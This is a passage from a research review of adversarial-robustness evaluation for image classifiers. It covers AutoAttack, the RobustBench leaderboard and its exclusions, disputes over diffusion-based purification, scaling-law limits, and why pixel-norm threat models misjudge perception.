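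Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences that had recently appeared at leading conferences, and their attacks reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the published figure. Most did no better than an undefended or baseline model. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues chose each defence to illustrate a different idea rather than sampling at random, so the result does not give a failure rate for all defences. But they made their selection before attacking the defences and reported every result.

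The new attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Many developers had reused an adaptive attack that broke somebody else's defence, without adjusting it to their own. Others had maximised an unsuitable loss, for which even a perfect search can end at an image that the network still classifies correctly. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier papers on broken defences contributed to the problem by presenting only the attack that finally worked, without explaining how it was found. They therefore included their own hypotheses and failed attempts.

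Several of the papers had claimed that their defence became stronger when combined with adversarial training, but many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. This can happen when the defence interferes with the attack during training, because the network then trains on examples that are too easy.

Within three years, nearly all developers were following the rule that they must attack their own defences, but the scores were still wrong. Nobody could tell from a paper how hard the developers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and must be carefully tailored to each defence.

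### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein posted their paper a few weeks later and drew a different practical conclusion. Guidelines were not enough, they argued, because even people who tried to follow them could end up with a bad evaluation. They wanted a test that gives a reasonable answer no matter who runs it. AutoAttack consists of four attacks:

1. **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss.** This is PGD with a step size that adjusts itself. It starts at 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole ball. At set checkpoints the program halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best image so far.
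2. **Auto-PGD with a loss that ignores scale.** This version tries for particular wrong labels, up to nine per image.
3. **FAB.** Instead of searching for the worst image inside the ball, FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. It succeeds if that change is smaller than ε.
4. **Square Attack.** This black-box attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the network. It needs no gradient, so masking cannot mislead it in the usual way.

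The loss in the second attack is the difference of logits ratio, where "logits" are the network's raw scores $z$. In its basic form it is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct category, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct category scores 10 and the next two score 4 and 2, the loss is −(10 − 4)/(10 − 2) = −0.75. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.75, so the trick in the linear example no longer works.

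An image counts as lost if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein fixed all the settings once and used them for every dataset and network, which is what they mean by "parameter-free". The attacks still have settings, but the person running the test has no decisions to make, and so no opportunity to make bad ones. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10 with ε at or just under 8/255:

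| Network | Clean accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

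On the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the three gradient attacks give nearly the same result. The k-winners-take-all network, one of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image therefore cause abrupt changes in its internal activity, and its designers intended this to make the gradient useless to attackers. On this network, the gradient attack FAB found no adversarial examples and the black-box attack did best, as one would expect when a defense masks its gradients.

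Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without randomness. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the developers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed much more computation. When adjusted for randomness, AutoAttack also gave lower scores than those published for all six randomised networks they tried.

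The standard test lowered networks' scores by different amounts, which changed their ranking. Croce and Hein list 25 networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The two with the highest reported scores, 68.7% and 66.9%, fell to 36.45% and 26.93%, which put them 17th and 22nd. The network of Mądry and colleagues lost three points and rose from 17th place to 10th. Seven networks with higher published scores than that 2017 baseline turned out to be less robust. Researchers who chose a method to build on by its published score would often have chosen a weaker one.

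### RobustBench's rules

Croce and colleagues turned the test into a standing competition called RobustBench. By 2021 its leaderboard had more than 120 entries, about half of them in the main category, CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255. It also had L∞ rankings for ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (photographs like CIFAR-10's, but in a hundred categories), and an L2 ranking for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.5. A separate track covered common corruptions, which are changes that can happen to a picture naturally. This track had no attacker and scored models by their average accuracy across types and degrees of corruption.

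To be listed, developers needed a public paper and had to hand over the trained network so that the organisers could run AutoAttack themselves. This meant that developers, who had the most to gain from a weak attack, no longer chose which attack was used. Their own AutoAttack results could be listed temporarily, marked as unverified.

The organisers also accepted outside evaluations. If another attack lowers accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard shows that figure in a separate column. AutoAttack also now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. The k-winners-take-all network prompted this rule. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, the network's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The automatic test had exposed most of the exaggeration in the original 52.4%, but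 someone had to examine that network to find the rest. To that extent Tramèr and colleagues were right about automation, though Croce and Hein had proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum.

Each of the leaderboard's three exclusions has to do with gradients:

- **Zero gradients.** Networks that round their inputs, for example, give gradient attacks nothing to follow. BPDA can get round this, but somebody has to choose a suitable substitute function for each defence.
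- **Randomness.** The same image can get different labels on different runs, so it is not even clear what robust accuracy should mean. Averaging over draws often helps the attacker, though not always enough.
- **Optimisation at test time.** Computing a gradient through every step of solving an optimisation problem is very difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues acknowledged that randomness can bring real robustness, and promised to lift the restrictions if someone developed a reliable standard test. Until then, they preferred a ranking they could trust to one open to every design. I think that was defensible in 2020, given how many of the excluded designs had already failed.

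### Did research move towards adversarial training?

Croce and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best entries on the leaderboard were still variants of PGD adversarial training, with additions such as extra data, early stopping and averaging the network's parameters. They also listed papers that already cited the leaderboard for the state of the art. A developer who wanted a visible rank therefore had good reason to improve adversarial training.

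But adversarial training was ahead before there was a leaderboard. Athalye and colleagues failed to refute it in 2018, when most of its rivals collapsed, and that result alone might have persuaded people to work on it. The leaderboard's exclusions also make it poor evidence about research as a whole, since it would show no randomised defences even if half the field were working on them. A count of defence papers by type, before and after 2020, would help to show whether researchers changed what they worked on. The re-ranking of existing networks is well established, but without such a count, a shift in research remains a plausible inference.

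### Passing a known test

A fixed public test creates a new risk, because developers can run AutoAttack after every change to a defence and keep whatever raises the score, even if the change helps only against the test's four attacks. Croce and colleagues acknowledged this risk and hoped that outside attacks would limit it. Their warning flag appears only when Square Attack does better than the gradient attacks, so it would miss a defence that hindered all four equally.

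Adversarial training can also mask gradients unintentionally. TRADES is a popular variant that balances accuracy on ordinary images against stability under attack. Some unstable TRADES runs produce networks that seem more robust than they are, and further training can sometimes undo the effect. Developers who rely on a quick PGD test to choose between runs may therefore pick a bad one.

A standard test doesn't help if reviewers don't insist on a sound evaluation. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Nicholas Carlini describes a defence that a leading security conference accepted even though the paper's own figures showed that the evaluation was faulty. The evaluation code had a bug, and when Carlini changed one line, the model's accuracy fell to 0%.

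### Diffusion-based purification

The largest recent dispute concerns diffusion-based purification, a type of defence that RobustBench's rule on randomness would exclude. A diffusion model is a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic images by removing the noise in many small steps. In purification, the defender adds some noise to an incoming image, has the diffusion model remove it, and classifies the result, hoping that the attacker's changes disappear along with the noise.

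Diffusion-based purification is hard to attack because it combines randomness with a long chain of computations. Storing everything needed for an exact gradient takes too much memory, so researchers used approximations. One approximation, used in BPDA, computes the gradient as if the purifier did nothing, which works for simple filters such as blurring. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this works much less well for a diffusion model because the model alters even clean images considerably.

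DiffPure's developers did use AutoAttack to test their defence, the best known of this type, but with estimated gradients. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), they reported 70.64% on CIFAR-10. *ADBM* (2024) then tested DiffPure using PGD with the full gradient, averaged over many random draws, and got 45.83%. Using a standard attack therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable result, because the attack depends on accurate gradients.

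Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found in *DiffBreak* that even the supposedly exact gradients were wrong. One common software library rounded the time steps, so the attack could compute gradients at slightly different steps from those the defence had used. In MimicDiffusion, another defence, the image influences the result only through a guidance signal, and earlier code left out the gradient through that signal. When Kassis and colleagues corrected such errors and kept the usual test on a single random draw, DiffPure's accuracy fell from a previously published 62.11% to 48.05%.

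They also objected to testing a random defence only once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *DiffHammer* that an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If an image counts as lost when any of ten purified copies gets a wrong label, DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack with corrected gradients is 17.19%. Part of that drop comes from the stricter definition. If each purified copy of an image has a 10% chance of getting a wrong label, the defender succeeds on a single try with probability 90%, but on all ten with probability only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%. Whether the stricter figure is appropriate depends on the application, because a login system can block someone after a few attempts, while a spammer can usually keep trying.

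Kassis and colleagues suggested that defenders purify an image several times and take a majority vote. With ten copies, DiffPure had 39.45% accuracy against AutoAttack. With 128 copies, MimicDiffusion had 25.78%, compared with the 92.67% its developers had reported. Each test used 256 images, so sampling error could explain a difference of a few points, but not a fall of more than 60.

The two groups disagree about what was wrong with the older attacks. Wang and colleagues blamed the averaging of gradients over random draws, which they thought gave the attacker conflicting directions, and designed a special attack to avoid it. Kassis and colleagues found that with corrected gradients, plain AutoAttack did about as well as the special attack against DiffPure under majority voting, and better against another purifier. That supports their view that gradient errors mattered more than the averaging.

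Finally, Kassis and colleagues replaced the norm limit with a perceptual measure of how different the image looks, and made smooth changes that spread over neighbouring pixels. This attack cut DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even with majority voting. Developers of newer purifiers have started to test against it. *TARO* (2026) reports 90.10% accuracy for its own method under this attack, where standard purifiers score 0%. *TARO* averaged gradients over 20 random draws, while Kassis and colleagues used 128 on CIFAR-10, so an independent test with more draws would be a sensible next step.

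## What did years of competition on one leaderboard achieve?

Under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classifies 44.04% of the test images correctly. The top network on RobustBench manages 73.71%. The leaderboard also includes networks older than itself, so it gives the best result for each year:

| Year | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that network | What was new |
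|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.04% | 87.14% | PGD adversarial training |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | Extra photographs without labels |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | Larger network, with extra photographs |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | Better data augmentation |
| 2022 | no new record | | |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million synthetic images |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic images, larger network |

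Researchers achieved almost three quarters of this rise before they had a leaderboard to compete on. The 65.87% network appeared in October 2020, the same month as RobustBench. Later points may have been harder to gain, however.

### What bought the gains

All the record networks used adversarial training, and the method changed little. The 2024 network used the WideResNet design from 2016 and trained against ten steps of PGD with TRADES, a loss from 2019. Most of the improvement came from more and better training images. Some leaderboard entries differ mainly in one respect, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much each change helped. The two numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth and width.

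| Change | Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% | 65.87% |
| Larger network | WideResNet-28-10 to 70-16 | 62.76% | 65.87% |
| 100 million synthetic images instead of 1 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 66.10% |
| Better image generator | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.10% | 70.69% |
| Refined network design | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% | 71.07% |
| New loss | WideResNet-28-10 | 67.31% | 67.73% |

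The first two rows come from one 2020 paper, while the other rows compare papers with different training settings. New loss functions mattered more in the early years. TRADES scored 53.08%, compared with 44.04% for the baseline with the same network design, although the TRADES developers used a slightly smaller limit of 7.9/255.

The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a far larger collection than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. RobustBench marks the networks that use such data, so the rest can in effect be ranked separately. In 2020 the best network trained without extra data scored 57.14%. Researchers then trained image generators on CIFAR-10 and used them to produce new images in the same ten categories. RobustBench does not count these images as extra data.

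*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) reached 60.6% this way, and claimed the best result in the "category of not using any extra real world data". Later that year, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, by Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, reached 66.10% with 100 million generated images. The leaderboard's categories evidently influenced how researchers presented their results. They may also have influenced the choice of method, but the ability to generate extra training images instead of collecting them would have been attractive anyway.

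Oddly, a generator trained on the original photographs can add something to them. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) argues that generated pictures vary more than the usual cropped or recombined copies and fill gaps between the originals. Realism can't fully explain the benefit, because Gowal and colleagues found that even unrealistic random images helped.

Better image generators brought the next large gain, and much of the credit belongs to people who improved them for other purposes. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used a newer diffusion model, and its largest network scored 65.54% with 1 million images, 67.92% with 5 million and 70.69% with 50 million. Training also became up to five times longer, so the extra images don't account for all of the increase.

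### The 75.28% that became 73.10%

The network with the highest AutoAttack score on the leaderboard, 75.28%, ranks second. It uses MeanSparse, a method from June 2024 that adds an operation to an already trained robust network to suppress small variations in its internal features. This operation interferes with gradient attacks. When attackers used BPDA to bypass it, accuracy fell to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse.

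MeanSparse did no better on two other networks. It appeared to raise the 2023 record from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adapted attack reduced that to 68.94%. On the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-100, it appeared to raise a network's score from 42.66% to 44.78%, but the adapted attack reduced that to 42.25%. The same had happened to a 2021 entry that added a component to the 66.56% network. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% under an attack computed on the original network.

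Such large corrections are rare. For 94 of the 98 robust networks on the main CIFAR-10 list, nobody has lowered AutoAttack's figure by more than half a point, though some of them may never have faced a serious custom attack. Still, MALT, an attack from 2024, lowered the score of the leading CIFAR-100 network by only 0.01 points, whereas the defences of 2018 often lost nearly all their reported robustness.

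### A forecast of where scaling ends

The 73.71% network came out of an attempt to explain why such a simple dataset was still unsolved. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images each. They then looked for a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the size of the network and its training set. One of their three versions is

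$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

$L$ is the TRADES loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, and $E'$ is the loss that remains however large they become. $B'$ and $E'$ also depend on the quality of the synthetic images, which Bartoldson and colleagues measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real images. Their best generator's images had an FID of 1.65, and a perfect generator's would have 0.

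The fitted constants show where the record network's errors come from. It has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. The formula gives it a loss of about 0.70, of which 0.06 is due to the limited size of the network, 0.07 to the limited number of images, and the remaining 0.56 or so to $E'$. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy with a fitted line, accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × $L$. On that line:

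- The record network should have about 73% robust accuracy, close to its actual score.
- An unlimited network with unlimited images of the same quality would level off at about 84%.
- With perfect images, $E'$ falls to 0.48 and accuracy levels off at about 90%.

Progress towards these limits is slow. Doubling both the network and the training set quadruples the computation, and by this formula it adds about one and a half points.

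Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. An ordinary training step takes about as much as running the network three times, while one with ten PGD steps takes as much as 27 runs. Training the record network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰, a billion times as many. By their estimate, that would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

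A later study found that the previous record holder had used its computation inefficiently. With the same amount of computation, a smaller network trained on more images scored 71.59%, compared with the record holder's 70.69%. The smaller network had 79 million parameters instead of 267 million. RobustBench has no column for training computation, so its ranking gave researchers no reason to use it more efficiently.

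Bartoldson and colleagues' forecast extrapolates far beyond any network they trained. It also covers only one family of networks and one training method, so a better algorithm might not level off at the same point. They conclude that meaningful progress requires better algorithms and network designs.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

The whole test relies on copying each photograph's label to its altered versions. Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether people agree with the copied labels.

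AutoAttack made the researchers' best network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team classified these attacked images, rated their confidence as low or high, and then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4 also classified the attacked images. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of these four chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. They called the other 727 images invalid.

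In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The attack had drawn a different object, such as a recognisable bird in place of a cat. In the others, people could not make out any object clearly.

The three people identified about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images on average. Assuming they would also have recognised all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the 90% at which the scaling law levels off, and Bartoldson and colleagues take the agreement as support for both estimates.

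Some of the points missing from the top score may therefore be out of reach. The network misses 26.29% of the test images. Invalid images account for about 7 of those 26 points, and the average person fails on about 9.5% of the test images. Subtracting either figure leaves roughly 17 to 19 points that a classifier with human eyesight could still gain. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images from the test, their network's score rose to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%.

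These figures are rough for several reasons:

- The participants were three researchers who worked on the project and knew the dataset.
- They also misread more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so the attack is not to blame for all of the 9.5 points.
- The attack targeted the network and not the participants. An attack that aimed at people might well push them below 90%.
- The 727 images are specific to this network. Another network would fail on other images, and the attack would alter them differently, so nobody can simply delete a fixed list from the test.

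*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites the 90% plateau and the invalid images as established findings. It is easy to accept that invalid images exist, because Bartoldson and colleagues print examples that readers can judge for themselves. Determining their exact share requires a larger study with outside participants.

The same problem may affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that their ten-step training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training would teach the network to label the altered picture a horse. They give only this example and do not measure how often this happens.

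### The cost in clean accuracy

RobustBench lists clean accuracy but ranks networks by robust accuracy. Its CIFAR-10 list includes one ordinarily trained network for comparison, in last place, with 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy. Measuring how much clean accuracy each design loses when it is made robust requires its clean accuracy with ordinary training, which papers on defences rarely give.

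In July 2026, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 robust networks from four of RobustBench's rankings with ordinary ones. The most informative comparison matches each robust network with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design:

| Ranking | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean loss, all matches | Mean loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.59 points | 7.92 points (41 networks) |
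| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.50 points | 4.04 points (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 17.47 points | 13.96 points (10 networks) |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.52 points | 8.52 points (30 networks) |

In the main CIFAR-10 ranking, the average robust network misclassifies about 12 or 13% of unaltered images, while a comparable ordinary network misclassifies about 5%. The best ordinary classifier on record misclassifies 0.5%, which is 12 points lower than the average robust network, but this gap also reflects differences in design and training data.

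About half of the matches, 94 of 184, are proxies. For instance, nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for WideResNet-70-16, so Bunzel used the 95.34% of the smaller WideResNet-40-8. Using proxies makes little difference on CIFAR-10 but a large one on CIFAR-100, where only ten networks have an exact match. Some captions in *VanillaBench* also contradict its tables. One states that no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy, even though the average is 87.49%. The figures above are from the tables.

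The averages include many old networks, and the loss in clean accuracy has since shrunk. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% clean accuracy. The record holder has 93.68%, less than two points below Bunzel's 95.34% for an ordinary network of similar design. The true loss is probably larger, because the ordinary network was trained without hundreds of millions of synthetic images and might have done better with them.

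Two entries from 2024 combine a robust network with an ordinary one. One reaches 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% robust accuracy, and the other reaches 95.19% and 69.71%. They rank eighth and sixth, though a company that expects few attacks might well prefer either to the record holder.

### What the competition did well

The competition succeeded at the problem it set. Between the 2017 baseline and the 2024 record, the error rate under attack fell from 56% to 26%. Clean accuracy also rose by more than six percentage points, so researchers did not gain robustness by giving up ordinary performance. The scores have mostly held up, unlike many published before AutoAttack.

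The networks have been useful too. RobustBench offers them for download, with the stated aim of making robust models as easy to use as possible. MeanSparse built on networks from the leaderboard, and Bartoldson and colleagues started from the training recipe of a leading entry. Attackers also benefit, since they can try new methods on networks with known scores.

The competition did less to produce new ideas for defence. Its largest gains came from more and better images and bigger networks, while changes to losses and network design in the later years each added less than half a point. That may be because scaling was the easiest way to a higher score, or because nobody had a better idea that survived AutoAttack, and the leaderboard doesn't show which.

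### No entries after 2024

The 98 robust networks on the main list include 18 from 2019, 25 from 2020, 23 from 2021, 17 from 2022, 4 from 2023 and 10 from 2024. The list had nothing newer in April 2026, and Bunzel found the same in July.

The gap after 2024 shows that the public contest for first place stalled, but not why. A leaderboard is a poor measure of researchers' interest. RobustBench's own description mentions more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness, so its entries were always a small selection. An attempt on the record now takes an enormous amount of computation, and the forecast of a plateau makes it less tempting. The organisers may also have stopped adding entries.

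Researchers are still working on the same problem. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still trains on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with up to 50 million synthetic images, and also uses the diffusion model to shape the classifier's internal representations. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses AutoAttack, among other attacks, to test an add-on for existing networks.

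Other researchers are trying to reduce the compute needed for adversarial training by using fewer attack steps. This can fail suddenly, leaving a network with almost no robustness to stronger attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) describes a safeguard that prevented such failures in all four runs. Without it, the method failed about half the time. The resulting small network has 50.45% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.46 points more than the strongest earlier fast method. It would rank about 75th on RobustBench, which does not account for training compute.

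## What did the norm ball leave out?

A small change to the pixels can turn one object into another, and a good classifier should then change its answer. Robust accuracy rewards it for keeping the same answer. The norm ball also excludes many changes that people would hardly notice.

### Two opposite errors

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a handwritten 3. If people still see a 3 but the model now classifies it as a 5, the model is too sensitive. If people now see a 5 but the model still classifies it as a 3, the model has the opposite fault, excessive invariance.

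Robust accuracy penalises only excessive sensitivity. It assigns the original label to every image in the ball, so if a perturbation turns a 3 into a 5, a model that answers 3 is marked right and one that answers 5 is marked wrong. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme example of a model that has learned nothing and assigns the same label to every image. No attack can change its answer, so its robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy at any ε.

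A more realistic example is a classifier that rounds every pixel to 0 (background) or 1 (ink) before it reads a digit. Rounding barely reduces accuracy on MNIST, where nearly all pixels are already close to 0 or 1. It also makes the classifier very robust in L∞, because an attacker limited to ε = 0.4 can't move a pixel from 0 or 1 past the rounding threshold of 0.5.

Now take a 4 with an open top, which would look like a 9 if a bar closed the gap. The attacker dims the strokes and paints a grey bar across the gap:

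| Part of the picture | Original | Altered | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strokes of the 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Gap at the top | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No pixel has changed by more than 0.4. The bar is two thirds as bright as the strokes, so most people would probably read the picture as a faded 9. Rounding the pixel values removes the bar and restores the original 4 exactly. The classifier outputs 4, which is scored as a success when measuring robust accuracy.

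### What people saw in altered digits

Jacobsen's group tested whether this happens with real defences, and the same five researchers repeated the study on a larger scale a year later in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). They started from 100 MNIST test digits. For each, a program searched the training set for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and resizing. It then altered the original towards that image within the limit. For the L0 norm, it kept only the clusters of changed pixels that seemed to matter, about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

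Forty people then labelled the results. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label:

| Limit | Automatic attack | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels | 55% | |
| L∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The automatic figures are approximate. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48% and 14% for the attacks that its table lists at 55% and 21%.

On the digits that had changed meaning, the robust networks matched human labels less often than an undefended network. In the L∞ test at ε = 0.3, the undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time and a network adversarially trained at that limit never did, though this comparison used only about 20 digits. In the L0 test, the undefended network matched human labels 80% of the time and the best robust network 58%. In the 2019 version, however, a different undefended network scored only 54%, slightly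 below two of the robust ones.

A second experiment is more convincing because it varied ε, the limit used in training. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with PGD at values of ε from 0 to 0.4. As ε rose, the networks became more robust in the usual sense but agreed with people less often on the altered digits. Even networks trained with ε below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

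Certificates don't prevent this error. One published network had a proof that at least 87% of its answers on the MNIST test set would stay correct under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it guarantees the original label even when the change has made that label wrong.

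Goodfellow's figure of 0.76 for the smallest L∞ distance between images of different digits holds only for the images in MNIST, which are centred and tidy. Someone with an image editor can draw images that fall between those digits. Because MNIST's training and test sets contain no such images, a network can become too invariant without losing ordinary accuracy.

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved robustness to large changes. They expected photographs to show the same problem once networks improved, and cited evidence that changes of about 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson's team later found invalid images among attacks on their record network, which suggests that the problem already begins at 8/255.

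### Why no radius is right

A smaller ε reduces excessive invariance, but it also excludes more harmless changes. Let ε* be the distance from an image to the nearest image with a different meaning. If ε is larger than ε*, the norm ball contains an image that should get a different label. If ε is smaller than ε*, the model may still fail on harmless changes larger than ε*. A single ε could avoid both errors only if every harmless change were smaller in norm than every meaningful one.

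Distances in pixel norms don't reliably match how different two images look to a person. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by an L2 distance of 19. Random noise with the same L2 norm was imperceptible.

They also proved that finding a distance with this property is as hard as solving the classification problem. With such a distance, anyone could correctly label any new image by comparing it with one labelled example of each category and choosing the closest. Researchers can still find imperfect distances that improve on the pixel norms.

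### A one-pixel shift

Harmless changes can be enormous in pixel norms. Take a CIFAR-10 photograph, 32 pixels on each side, with a dark left half and a right half that is 200 brightness steps lighter. Turn the camera very slightly, so that the scene moves one pixel to the right. One column of 32 pixels goes from light to dark. Each pixel has three colour values, so 96 values change by 200/255 ≈ 0.78, and for any finite $p$ the distance is

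$$\|v\|_p = \frac{200}{255} \times 96^{1/p}$$

This is always more than 0.78, whatever the value of $p$. In the usual norms:

- The L∞ distance is 0.78, which is 25 times the leaderboard's limit of 8/255.
- The L2 distance is 7.7, about 15 times the leaderboard's limit of 0.5.
- The L1 distance, the sum of all the changes, is 75. *S2O* (2026), which proposes a training method, tests CIFAR-10 networks with an L1 limit of 12.
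- The L0 distance is 32 pixels, more than it took to turn one handwritten digit into another.

Hardly anyone would notice if an image shifted by one pixel, but such a shift often changes a network's prediction. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reported that a fixed one-pixel shift fooled the networks of the time in 30% of cases. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested newer models on ImageNet photographs, letting an attacker choose the direction of a one-pixel shift. The predicted label changed for about 7% of images with DINOv2 and 15% with OpenCLIP, two models trained on very large image collections.

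Many applications use such a model's internal representation of an image instead of a label. Shifman and Weiss used these representations to find each image's closest match among 1,300 others. Shifting the image by one pixel changed the match for 38% of images with DINOv2 and 43% with OpenCLIP. They reduced this to about 5% without retraining, by using a fixed rule to select which part of the image to feed the model. The rule usually selects the same part after a shift. A ranking by L∞ accuracy would not reflect this improvement.

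Larger movements reduce accuracy more. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) let an attacker rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to about a tenth of their width. People can see these changes but would still recognise the object. When the attacker tried every combination on a grid of rotations and shifts, accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

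Engstrom and colleagues found that robustness to pixel changes did not imply robustness to rotations and shifts of the image. Gradient attacks, which work well for pixel changes, often missed the most harmful rotation because the loss rises and falls many times as an image turns.

### What people notice

Another norm might still fit human perception better. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) tested all the norms at once. The researchers showed people a photograph and let them strengthen a change to it step by step until the change was just noticeable. After excluding inattentive participants, they had data from 42 people.

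Sen and colleagues compared two changes to a picture of a cat. Each altered 288 colour values by the same amount, but one scattered the altered values at random and the other placed them around the cat's eyes. At equal strength the two changes have the same size in every Lp norm, so if any Lp norm matched perception, people should have noticed both at the same strength. The median participant noticed the scattered change at a strength of 62 and the one around the eyes at 37. The study used only three photographs, but one clear counterexample is enough to reject the whole family of norms. The L3 norm, which hardly anyone uses, came closest to matching perception.

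A survey of 32 papers on attacks found that 27 used pixel norms. About half of those did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms matched human perception, and the rest gave no reason. This is some of the most direct evidence that researchers adopted the norm ball by imitation, though the survey covered only papers with more than 100 citations.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaced the pixel norm with LPIPS, a learned distance. LPIPS runs both images through a neural network and compares the internal activity they produce, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. This should be closer to what people see, although Sen and colleagues had found that a distance based on a network's representation did not fit their participants' responses either.

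### Attacks that nobody trained for

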